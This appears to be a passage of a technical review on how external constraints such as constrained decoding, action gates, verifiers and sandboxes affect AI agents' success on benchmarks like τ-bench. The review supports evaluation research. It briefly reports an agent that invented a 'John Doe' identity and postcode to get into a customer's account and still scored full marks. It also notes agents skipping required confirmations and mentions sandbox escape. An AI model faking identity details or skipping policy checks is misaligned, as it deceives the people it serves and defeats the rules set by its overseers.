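# Do external constraints make AI agents more or less capable? The evidence

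## What an external constraint is and how its effect is measured

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Agents write and test software, search the web to answer research questions, operate ordinary computer programs and handle customer-service requests. Because their actions have effects outside the conversation, developers place limits on them, such as a required output format, a list of forbidden actions, a program that checks each action against company policy, or a narrow set of permissions. An external constraint is any such limit that comes from outside the model and does not change its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

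Some researchers have found that agents complete more tasks under these limits, while others have found that they complete fewer. Much of the disagreement comes from using "constraint" for several quite different devices and from defining a completed task differently.

### One request, from model to database

Suppose a customer who booked an economy ticket a week ago writes to the airline to cancel it and get a refund because her plans have changed. The rules and tools in this example come from the airline scenario that Yao, Shinn and colleagues built for *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents.

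A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can't open the airline's database itself, so software around the model does that. The software gives the model the airline's written policy, a list of tools and the customer's message. The model then writes a short piece of structured text that names a tool, `get_reservation_details`, and gives a reservation number. The software recognises this as a tool call, runs the matching function on the database, and adds the record to the text the model sees.

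The record shows a week-old economy ticket with no travel insurance. Under the policy, anyone may cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business passengers may always cancel, while economy passengers need insurance and a reason that it covers. The model should therefore refuse. But the `cancel_reservation` tool doesn't check any of these conditions, so if the model calls it anyway, the cancellation goes through.

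The harness is the software and instructions that turn a model into an agent. In this story, it is everything between the model and the database. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) excludes from the harness the model's weights and the environment the agent acts on, which here is the reservation database. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the formula agent = model + harness and counts safety controls as part of the harness.

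Adding a constraint means changing the harness, and harness changes can have large effects. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 programming tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The test did not equalise the computing power the two harnesses used, so some of the gap may reflect that difference. Still, an agent's score reflects both the model and the harness, so a study of constraints has to hold the rest of the harness fixed.

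### Four places where a constraint can act

The earliest point at which a constraint can act is while the model generates text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a given grammar or rule, so the model can choose only from the rest. An airline could use it to guarantee that each tool call is valid JSON, a format programs commonly use to exchange data, or that it names a tool that exists.

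A developer can also put the rule in the instructions, as the airline's policy document does. This is the weakest of the four because nothing enforces it. Gertler and colleagues describe such instructions as guidance that the model can see, and contrast them with checks that run outside its discretion. A model can misread the cancellation rules, or fail to apply them forty messages later.

A third option is to check each tool call after the model proposes it and before it runs. The check can be done by a gate, which is a deterministic program that allows or rejects the call, or by a verifier, which is a language model that reads the call and judges it. For the cancellation, a gate would look up the booking time, the cabin class and the insurance, and reject the call if the conditions aren't met. A rejection usually comes with a reason, and the agent gets another try. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah,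 Sah and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop block-and-revise and allows three attempts per turn. τ-bench's own tools already include some checks of this type, so even the "unconstrained" agent in a τ-bench experiment is under some constraints. For example, if an agent tries to charge a card that is missing from the customer's profile, it gets an error message.

Finally, the developer can limit the agent's tools and access by removing the cancellation tool, requiring a human's approval for each use of it, or confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer system. Gertler and colleagues distinguish permissions from sandboxes because they fail separately. An agent can do unauthorised damage inside an intact sandbox, and approval rules don't help once a process has escaped the sandbox. Removing `cancel_reservation` prevents all wrongful cancellations, but it also prevents legitimate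 ones, such as for the passenger who booked this morning.

Constraints that act in the same place can rule out different things. A format constraint restricts how an answer is presented, for example by requiring valid JSON. A validity constraint rules out answers or actions known to be wrong, such as illegal moves in chess. Constrained decoding can enforce either kind, which often causes confusion when people cite results about "constrained decoding" in general.

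A constraint is sound if it excludes no correct answer or action. For example, a gate that encodes the airline's cancellation rules exactly is sound, but a simpler gate that rejects every economy cancellation after the first 24 hours is unsound because it blocks cancellations that the rules allow, such as one by an insured passenger who fell ill.

External constraints differ from safety training, in which developers adjust the weights so that the model itself tends to refuse or avoid certain actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists both safety training and runtime blocking as ways of enforcing rules. But a trained tendency stays with the model in every harness, whereas a company can add an external constraint to a model it did not build and cannot retrain, and remove it the next day. External constraints are also easier to study,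 because an experimenter can run the same weights with and without them. The two do overlap a little. Gertler and colleagues point out that developers now train models together with particular harnesses, so a model may handle a familiar kind of restriction better than an unfamiliar one.

### What to count

Raw success is the share of tasks an agent completes, whether or not it broke a rule on the way. Compliant success is the share it completes with no rule broken. For n runs, let Rᵢ be 1 if run i completed its task and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule during the run and 0 otherwise. Then:

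- raw success = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ
- compliant success = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

Sah and colleagues call these formulas "success rate" and "safe success rate", and describe a run that counts only towards the first. A retail customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share identifying details. The agent entered a made-up name, "John Doe", and a made-up postcode, 12345. The tool accepted them, the agent gained access to an account, and the run received full marks.

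Three further measures describe what happens when a constraint intervenes. The recovery rate is the share of runs that still succeed after a block. A low rate may overstate the harm done by blocking, since agents probably get blocked more often on hard tasks, and many of those runs would have failed anyway. A false block is the rejection of an action that was permitted and useful. The safety tax is the performance, time or money lost to a safety measure. Sah and colleagues measure the time and money in extra model calls and tokens. Few others measure them. Of the six enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, only one came with a figure for its overhead. They also found that other benchmarks had not adopted the safe success rate, so much of the literature reports only raw success.

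Measuring compliant success instead of raw success can reverse a conclusion. In an example with invented numbers, an agent attempts 100 tasks, first without a gate and then with one that catches every rule violation.

| Invented example, 100 tasks | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no rule broken | 35 | 42 |
| Completed, a rule broken | 25 | 0 |
| Failed | 40 | 58 |
| Raw success | 60% | 42% |
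| Compliant success | 35% | 42% |

In 10 of the 25 runs that used to succeed by breaking a rule, the agent finds a permitted route after the gate blocks it. The other 15 fail. Of the 35 clean runs, 3 now fail because of a false block. The gate also blocks an action in 12 of the 40 runs that were already failing, and those 12 still fail. In total, the gate blocks 40 runs and 10 of them recover, a recovery rate of 25%.

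The gate lowers raw success by 18 percentage points, which is the safety tax, but raises compliant success by 7. That gain depends on recovery, since 10 runs recovered and 3 were lost to false blocks. If no run had recovered, compliant success would have dropped to 32%, and the gate would have made the agent worse at getting tasks done on both measures, though it would still have prevented 25 breaches. Raw success can also rise under a gate if a rejection alerts the agent to a mistake, such as a wrong reservation number, in a run that would otherwise have failed.

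### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Much of the evidence on blocking comes from τ-bench, which has 115 retail tasks, such as returning or exchanging an order, and 50 airline tasks. In each task, the agent gets a written policy and a set of tools, and talks to a customer played by another language model. The simulated customer follows a private instruction that specifies who they are and what they want. Yao and colleagues wrote these instructions so that only one final state of the database is correct under the policy. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches that state and that the agent's messages included any required facts, such as a refund amount. The run scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

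This design lets the agent take any path and needs no human judge. It also means that τ-bench's raw success already includes some compliance. The correct outcome for the customer with the week-old economy ticket is an unchanged reservation, so an agent that cancels it fails the task. A gate that stops the forbidden cancellation could therefore raise raw success. Raw success doesn't capture breaches that leave no trace in the final database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which the policy forbids, and still score 1. Researchers have to check the conversation record to find such breaches.

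An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing, because they require no change to the database and no particular information. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that quits immediately scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. GPT-4o, the best model in the original 2024 tests, scored 35.2% on the airline tasks. An agent under a constraint that blocks nearly everything would therefore get a respectable airline score, so the retail results are a more reliable measure of such a constraint's effect.

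Benchmarks can also contain faulty tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard page lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, and points to a cleaned set of the other 26. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points, and agents are inconsistent from run to run. GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight of eight attempts was under 25%. A difference of a few points between a constrained and an unconstrained agent can easily be noise unless the experimenters repeated the runs.

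*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the airline and retail tasks and added 114 telephone-support tasks in which the customer also has tools. The agent may have to talk the customer through switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone, and the grader then checks conditions such as whether the service is connected. Having a phone to consult made the simulated customer more dependable, with an error rate of 16% in the telecom tasks (6% for critical errors) against 40% in retail (12%). In *τ²-Bench*, a single expected end state can still be too strict. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better.

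*Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues more broadly that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. This is less of a problem when comparing the same agent with and without a constraint, since both versions face the same simulated customer. It could still bias the result if the constraint makes the agent ask more questions, because each extra exchange gives the simulated customer another chance to make a mistake. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since added a broad set of community fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The fixes came with τ³-bench, which Barres says was released on March 18, 2026, so scores from before and after that release are not strictly comparable.

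### Three candidate mechanisms

Three mechanisms could raise or lower these scores. Error pruning means that a constraint removes wrong options, so a larger share of the remaining options is right. Reduced search means that the agent has fewer routes to explore, which saves steps when the removed routes would have failed but reduces successes when one of them led to the goal. Format distortion means that a required format makes the model write text it would otherwise have been unlikely to write, and the substance of the answer suffers. One constraint can trigger more than one of these mechanisms. For example, a rule that every tool call must be valid JSON and name an existing tool prunes errors but may also distort the answer.

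## What theory predicts about constrained agents

An agent that always chose the best option open to it could never gain from a constraint. Let A be the set of actions it could take, C the part of A that the constraint leaves open, and U(a) the value of action a for the task. Every member of C is also a member of A, so:

- max U(a) over C ≤ max U(a) over A

A perfect optimiser does equally well with or without a constraint if the set of allowed actions, C, still contains a best action. A sound constraint therefore doesn't reduce its performance, an unsound one may, and neither can improve it. If real agents were perfect optimisers, any experiment that showed a gain from a constraint would have to contain a mistake.

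But the argument only holds for an agent that can work out U(a) for every option, and language models can't. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) formulate structured generation as a maximisation of this kind, where the goal is to produce outputs that are as useful as possible on average without ever breaking the format. They point out that the usefulness of an output is typically unavailable while the model is generating it. Constrained decoding therefore stays close to the model's own probabilities instead of maximising usefulness, and the model gives some probability to wrong answers.

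Suppose a prize lies behind one of ten doors and an agent opens one at random. It wins 10% of the time, or 20% if five of the empty doors are locked. This improvement is a simple example of error pruning. A perfect optimiser would win every time either way. For a fallible agent, the effect of a constraint depends on which options it removes and how the probability of choosing them is redistributed among the rest.

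### How masking changes the odds of a right answer

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) work out the effect for a single answer. They hold fixed the prompt and any reasoning the model has already written, and assume that one sequence of T tokens is the right answer.

1. Without a constraint, the probability of the right answer is P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T, where p_t is the probability of its t-th token given the tokens before it.
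2. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero ("masking") and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z_t, so that they add up to 1 again. Z_t is the probability that the model itself gave to the allowed tokens at that step.
3. If the right answer obeys the constraint, the mask never removes any of its tokens, and each p_t becomes p_t / Z_t.
4. Multiplying these together gives P/Z, where Z = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T.

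No Z_t can exceed 1, so P/Z is at least P. It is strictly larger if the mask removes a token with nonzero probability at any step of the right answer. A model that already keeps to the format has Z = 1 and gains nothing. A validity constraint that uses knowledge of the task usually removes more than a format rule alone. For example, answers in the AIME mathematics competition are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a constraint that encodes this makes Z smaller and the gain larger.

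The result requires a sound constraint, and the same prompt and prior reasoning with and without the mask. At least one allowed token must also have positive probability at every step, or the model gets stuck. The proof covers a single right answer written in one way, but it extends to tasks with many right answers, such as writing a program, as long as the constraint allows all of them. The probability of each right answer then rises or stays the same.

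*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the accuracy lost by asking for a format, which makes the model reason and format in the same output, from the accuracy lost by masking tokens. It attributes most of the loss to the request. The P/Z result concerns only the mask, not the change to the prompt, so accuracy can still fall when a developer adds a format request and a mask together.

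A hypothetical model gives valid, right answers 40% of the time, valid but wrong answers 35% of the time, and invalid answers 25% of the time. If masking removes the invalid answers in a single step, the chance of a right answer rises from 40% to 53% (40/75).

The gain depends on scoring every invalid answer as a failure. If half of the invalid answers were right but badly formatted, and a lenient scorer accepted them, the unconstrained model would score 40 + 12.5 = 52.5%, and masking would add less than one point. If 14 of every 25 invalid answers were right, masking would lower the score. In this one-step case, masking improves on the lenient score only if valid answers are right more often than invalid ones.

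Nguyen and colleagues run into this problem. Some models produce correct JSON but wrap it in a Markdown code fence, the marks that tell a program to display text as code. Many applications accept such output, but Nguyen and colleagues count it as a failure. They concede that a developer who wants to accept it must also write a constraint that allows it. Otherwise the constraint is no longer sound, because it excludes answers that the scorer counts as right.

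### Why the same formula also describes a cost

Avinash Reddy and colleagues derive the same P/Z formula but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. They define a "projection tax" as the sum of log(1/Z_t) over the steps of an answer, averaged over the answers the constrained model gives. It measures how far the mask shifts the model's output distribution from the unconstrained one. A model that would normally begin with "The answer is 14" gives very little probability to an opening brace. If the mask forces it to write a brace, a quotation mark and a field name, the model has to continue from text it would rarely have written, and its answer may change.

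A model's answers to the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81 illustrate format distortion. Under a mask that required JSON from the first token, the model gave x as 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it first wrote an unconstrained draft and then put the result into JSON, it correctly gave 14.

The optimistic and pessimistic readings are compatible because they use different baselines. Imagine a model that is right 70% of the time when it answers in ordinary prose. It opens with a brace only 1% of the time, and is right in 40% of those cases. If only JSON answers count, the unconstrained model scores 0.4% and the masked model scores 40%, a hundredfold gain. If a person reads the answers and accepts either format, the unconstrained model scores about 70%, and masking lowers the score by 30 points. The first comparison fits an airline's booking system, which can't run a tool call it can't parse. But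 the airline could also let the model write prose first and convert it afterwards, so the second comparison shows how much accuracy it gives up by masking instead.

Avinash Reddy and colleagues also prove that, if usefulness runs from 0 to 1 and invalid outputs count as 0, masking can change average usefulness by at most the square root of half the projection tax. In the 40/35/25 example the tax is log(1/0.75), or about 0.29, which gives a limit of 38 points. The actual change is an increase of 13 points. Under this scoring rule masking can't reduce average usefulness, because it never lowers the probability of a valid output. A small Z is therefore a sign that the mask is changing a lot, but not that the change is harmful. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) similarly treats the quantity as a diagnostic of distortion that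 guarantees nothing about any particular run in which the model always takes its most probable token.

### Constraints that exclude right answers

If a constraint excludes the only right answer, success falls to zero. More often it excludes some right answers and leaves others, which the model may be bad at finding. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, describe a case from TypeScript, a programming language in which a function can call another defined later in the file. A constraint that checks the program token by token can't tell whether the definition will appear later, and the checker they studied didn't support such calls.

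The task was to count the even and odd palindromes up to n. The model began to write a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined later. The checker blocked the name after `is`, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that does something else. It then wrote a helper function, `isN`, that the program never used. The program followed all the type rules but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the same obstacle made the model repeat itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

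The same exclusion would do no harm to a model that always defines its functions first. Biagiola and colleagues argue that the constraint has to match both the language and the habits of the model, and that a developer can repair a mismatch by widening the constraint or by retraining the model to write within it. (They call a constraint "complete" if it admits every valid program, which is close to what Nguyen and colleagues mean by "sound".)

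### Constraints that leave no room for reasoning

A constraint that allows the right answer can still prevent the model from working it out. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) proves a version of this for constraints that permit only a finite set of final answers. Suppose a model is given a list of one-way roads between towns and asked whether a driver can get from town s to town t. If its entire output must be "yes" or "no", it has to answer in a single step, which passes the input through a fixed number of layers however many roads there are.

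Earlier work showed that constant-depth threshold circuits, a limited kind of computer that performs only a fixed number of operations in sequence, can reproduce one step of a language model. These circuits solve the problems in a class called TC⁰. The road problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, so a model limited to one step can't solve it in general unless TC⁰ and NL are the same, which complexity theorists widely believe is false. This limit disappears if the model can write intermediate steps. For any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), some fixed-depth language model can imitate it by writing one token per step of the computation.

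This is consistent with the P/Z result, which takes the prior reasoning as given, whereas here the constraint prevents that reasoning. The remedy is to let the model write free text before a constrained answer, and Banerjee and colleagues prove that a grammar that allows this restores the lost power. Their system, CRANE, applies the mask only after the model produces a marker that opens the final answer. Models that reason in a separate trace before they answer can also reason freely, provided the constraint doesn't apply to the trace.

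The theorem applies only to inputs that grow without limit, so a real model may well answer correctly about ten towns in one step. It also doesn't cover infinite sets of permitted outputs, such as JSON with a free-text field, where the model can put its reasoning inside the format. The positive half shows that a suitable model exists, but not that training will produce it.

Some constraints prescribe the reasoning itself, for example by making the model begin with a set phrase. Nguyen and colleagues find that theory can predict little about their effect. Success would fall to zero if a constraint removed every good line of reasoning and rise to 100% if it kept only good ones. Real constraints keep some good and some bad lines, so they could raise or lower success.

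### Distorted odds among valid answers

Masking can also favour the wrong valid answer. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a grammar that permits 17 strings of five binary digits, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through the simplest case, in which the model gives all 32 five-digit strings the same probability.

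| String | Model alone | With masking | Model restricted to valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 strings that start with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the other 15 strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

Both 0 and 1 are legal first digits, so the mask leaves each with a probability of 1/2. But after a 0 the only legal continuation is four more zeros, so half of all outputs are 00000. In the P/Z formula, Z is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for each string that starts with 1. If the right answer is 10101, masking leaves its probability at 1/32. The guarantee holds because this probability hasn't fallen, but the whole gain went to 00000. Drawing strings repeatedly until a valid one came up would give 10101 a probability of 1/17, nearly twice as high.

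A real model, Mixtral-8x7B, showed the same pattern when Park and colleagues asked it for a binary string that ends in 1. It complied around 90% of the time without a constraint and 30% of the time with the grammar enforced, because it so often started with 0, after which the grammar didn't allow a string ending in 1. The 90% is a lenient baseline because it includes strings of any length, many of which the grammar would have rejected.

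The exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would finish with a valid output. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality. In the table's example it is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which gives the correct odds of 1 to 16 for 0 against 1 as the first digit. Real grammars are too complex to compute it exactly in reasonable time, so Park and colleagues estimate it by sampling repeatedly. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that their method can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

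Özgü and colleagues approximate the correction with less computation by training a small program to predict it from information the masking software already keeps about its position in the grammar. On average, this reduced the divergence from the ideal distribution by a factor of four to five compared with masking, and took at most 1.25 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model itself under the mask and rewards complete outputs, which requires access to the weights. Correcting the odds only restores the model's own relative probabilities among valid answers, so it helps accuracy to the extent that those probabilities favored correct answers.

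### From tokens to actions

The effect of a gate on success follows from simple bookkeeping. Let b be the share of runs in which the gate fires at least once, r the recovery rate in those runs, and s the share of the same runs that would have succeeded without the gate. If u is the success rate of all the other runs, then:

- success without the gate = (1 − b) × u + b × s
- success with the gate = (1 − b) × u + b × r
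- change in success = b × (r − s)

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses a decomposition of this kind, multiplying the share of cases in which a gate fires by the average effect in those cases. The sign of the change depends only on whether r exceeds s. Firing more often makes the change larger, whether it is positive or negative.

The same formula applies to masking. In the 40/35/25 example, the mask removes 25% of answers, so b is 25%. The model then chooses again from the valid answers, of which 53.3% are right, so r is 53.3%. A strict scorer would have failed every removed answer, so s is zero and the gain is 0.25 × 53.3, or 13.3 points. The lenient scorer would have passed half of them, so s is 50% and the gain is 0.8 points.

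The formula also reproduces the results of the earlier invented example of 100 tasks, where b is 40% and r is 25%. Without the gate, 28 of the 40 blocked runs would have completed the task, so for raw success s is 70% and the change is 0.4 × (25 − 70) = −18 points. Of those 28 runs, 25 would have succeeded by breaking a rule. That leaves 3 of the 40 that would have succeeded within the rules, so for compliant success s is 7.5% and the change is 0.4 × (25 − 7.5) = +7 points.

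A benchmark's scoring can thus determine the result in advance. When a forbidden action ruins the final database, as a wrongful cancellation does in τ-bench, s is close to zero for correctly blocked runs. Almost any recovery is then a gain, even if the agent gives up and leaves the reservation alone. When the scoring rewards a forbidden shortcut, s is high and the gate will appear to hurt performance. If the tool already blocks the forbidden action, r and s are about equal and the gate adds little, as Vikas Reddy and colleagues point out.

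Researchers can rarely observe s, the share of blocked runs that would have succeeded, because they can't see how a blocked run would have ended. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) avoids this problem by using a verifier that judges each run only after it has finished. On retail tasks, the verifier rejected 99 of 229 runs, and 16 of those 99 had reached a valid outcome, so s was about 16%. The agent could not try again, so the recovery rate r was zero and the verifier discarded 16 of the 92 valid runs, or 17%. However, it also reduced the share of runs that passed as complete despite a wrong outcome from 57% to 21%. If the agent had been able to retry rejected runs, a recovery rate above 16% would have produced a net gain in valid outcomes.

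To recover from a rejection, an agent needs a permitted route to the goal and enough remaining turns to take it. Sah and colleagues found that runs with both a verifier rejection and an ordinary tool error, 19% of the total, succeeded less often than any other group. They suggest that the errors use up turns and leave the agent less able to cope with a rejection, though harder tasks probably produce more errors and more rejections.

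The problem with 00000 can also occur with actions. Suppose a customer wants a return trip for under $500 and a gate rejects any booking that would take the total above that. The agent buys an outbound flight for $400, which passes. Every return flight costs more than $100, so the gate rejects them all, even though a cheaper outbound flight would have left enough money. Each rejection is correct, but the agent can recover only if it can undo the first booking.

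The formula also assumes that a gate makes no difference until it blocks an action. That is reasonable for a program that sits silently between the agent and its tools. It is less reasonable when the developer also describes the rules in the prompt or removes a tool from the list, because the agent may then plan differently from the start, which can change even the runs in which nothing is blocked.

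## Experiments on required output formats

In theory, a required format can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how much it differs from the model's usual way of writing and on whether the scorer accepts badly formatted answers. Researchers have argued about the size of these effects since 2024. Most of their evidence comes from single questions with a known answer, and some began studying tool calls only recently.

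### How the dispute began

Tam, Wu and colleagues (*Let Me Speak Freely?*, 2024) gave five models the same tasks in free text and in formats such as JSON. One task, Last Letter, lists four names and asks for the last letter of each, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems, and DDXPlus asks for a medical diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases. The researchers either asked for JSON in the prompt or switched on JSON mode, a setting that AI companies offer to make the output valid JSON. Another model, Claude 3 Haiku, then extracted the answer from each response.

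| Accuracy (%) | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, DDXPlus | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, DDXPlus | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that formats hurt reasoning, and that they can help with classification because they narrow the possible answers.

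Some of the largest losses had mundane causes. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.8% in JSON mode because it put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response, so it answered before working through the problem. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K when the prompt specified the JSON fields, but 60% of its responses in that condition had parsing errors. It scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying fields. Parsing errors can't explain Llama's drop from 70.1% to 28.0% on Last Letter, however, because only 0.15% of its responses had them.

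Later that year Will Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, on behalf of .txt, a company that sells structured-generation software. He objected mainly that the prompts were not equivalent. The free-text prompt described the expected answer, whereas a JSON-mode prompt for Llama-3-8B told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, the fields or JSON. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on the same model. With structure enforced, accuracy rose from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter, and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects, which asks who holds which item after a series of swaps.

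These gains are small, and they come from a company with a commercial interest in the result. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so 4 points is six answers. Kurt's structured version also allowed only four capital letters in the answer field, which is a validity constraint as well as a format constraint. More importantly, the 73% baseline on Last Letter came from answers already in JSON. Both results could be right, because Kurt measured what enforcement adds once the prompt has asked for JSON, while Tam and colleagues compared JSON with free text.

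Kurt also showed how much scores depend on the method used to extract answers. He scored one set of free-text responses from the original experiment in three ways. A strict search pattern gave 35%, extraction by Claude 3 Haiku gave 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns gave 61%. That 26-point range is larger than most of the format effects researchers have since reported.

His point about prompts fits a test of Google's Gemini in dylancastillo.co's *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*. Gemini scored 97% on Shuffled Objects in free text, but 86% when the schema (the list of required fields) was in the model's configuration but not in the prompt. Across both ways of supplying the schema, structured outputs did about as well as free text.

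### Separating the request from the mask

In *The Format Tax* (April 2026), Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models under three main conditions: a prompt that doesn't mention a format, a prompt that requests one, and the same request with a mask that blocks invalid tokens. They left out the mask without a format request because it produced incoherent output.

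The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tasks were competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The templates put the reasoning before the answer, in separate sections, which avoids the ordering problem that GPT-3.5 had.

On average, the request lowered the scores of the six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) by 3.9 points, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues tested each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format for statistically significant losses or gains. They found 39, of which 36 were already present with the request alone and 3 appeared only under the mask. Adding examples or a schema description to the prompt left most of the loss in place.

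The average understates the mask's effect in some settings. For mathematics in JSON, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points without the mask and 11.0 with it. The loss for SmolLM3-3B, the smallest model, rose from 11.9 points to 22.8. But the mask helped Nemotron3-nano, which lost 24.7 points when asked for mathematics in LaTeX and only 4.2 when the mask enforced the format. So the mask usually affects performance less than the request does, but a developer can't assume that the mask is harmless for a particular model and format.

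Format requests also hurt writing. Qwen3-8B's score on open-ended writing tasks fell by 13.7 points, from 51.5%, when it had to write in LaTeX. The score was still 10.1 points below the free-text baseline after Lee and colleagues removed the markup, so a bias against markup in the judge, another language model, is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

The four closed models gave a different picture on the reasoning tasks:

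| Average change from free text (points) | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The three newer models performed no worse with the request. Most of the gains for GPT-5.4-nano and Grok came from the logic puzzles, where a template with a place for reasoning seems to have made them work through the clues more reliably. Lee and colleagues read 100 of the puzzle pairs that each model got right only with structure, and found that the free-text failures were mostly real reasoning errors. Nobody outside the companies knows why these models cope better, and four models from three companies are too few to support a general claim about closed models.

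GPT-5.4-nano's scores collapsed only when XML, Markdown or LaTeX was enforced. With enforced JSON it stayed within 5 points of its free-text score on every task, but with enforced XML its mathematics score fell by 59 points. Its answers shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a note to "proceed to solve" the problem. On the same XML prompt, the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues think the newer model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON and didn't carry over to other grammars. If so, a model's resistance to the format tax depends partly on how familiar it is with the required format.

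### Matched prompts and validity constraints

Nguyen and colleagues approached the question from the other side in October 2026. They kept the prompt and expected format the same and varied only the mask. Of their eleven open models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, ten solved the tasks and the largest extracted answers from other models' reasoning. The models answered in three ways:

- inside JSON, with a reason field and an answer field
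- in prose followed by a short JSON answer, all in one pass
- in prose, after which the extractor model wrote the answer in a separate call

Nguyen and colleagues tested two kinds of mask. The format mask fixed the JSON structure but allowed any text as the answer. The validity mask also used knowledge of the task, such as the fact that a Last Letter answer has exactly four letters. With both masks, the models did at least as well as they did without a mask in nearly every comparison.

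The validity constraint produced its largest gain, 17.4 points, for Llama3-8B on Last Letter when the model wrote prose first. The model scored 53.6% both without a mask and with the format mask alone, and 71.0% when its answer also had to have four letters.

The 17.4-point gain probably didn't come from better reasoning. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya" as its answer. The mask forced a fourth letter, and the model wrote "oyaa". In another, the model wrote "h e n e", which the exact-match scorer rejected because of the spaces. A more forgiving scorer would have accepted it, as Kurt's flexible patterns did with similar answers. When the extractor model read Llama's free reasoning and wrote out the answer without a mask, accuracy was 68.7%, so most of the gain could come from careful copying. That is still useful to a company whose software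 needs the right string, and it costs almost nothing, but it doesn't mean that a constraint made Llama better at the task itself.

Constraints on the reasoning gave mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step" and tested them on problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. Qwen3.5-27B scored about 2 points higher, which is less than the standard deviation of 4 to 6 points between its runs. Qwen3.5-4B scored 6.6 points lower. This drop is harder to attribute to chance because it exceeds that model's standard deviation of 3 to 6 points.

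### How much of the disagreement is scoring?

Lee and colleagues found that masking slightly hurts performance, while Nguyen and colleagues found that it helps. Both attribute most of the gap between JSON and free text to the prompt, so they disagree only about the effect of masking. In scoring, Lee and colleagues recover the answer from badly formatted text where they can, whereas Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if their parser can't extract it.

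If scoring explains the difference, a format mask should help in the second study only where many answers were unreadable to begin with. Nguyen and colleagues published enough detail to check this. Here are six of their models answering inside JSON on an eight-name version of Last Letter:

| Model | Readable without mask | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with format mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
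| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.8% | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.4% | 69.3% | 79.3% |
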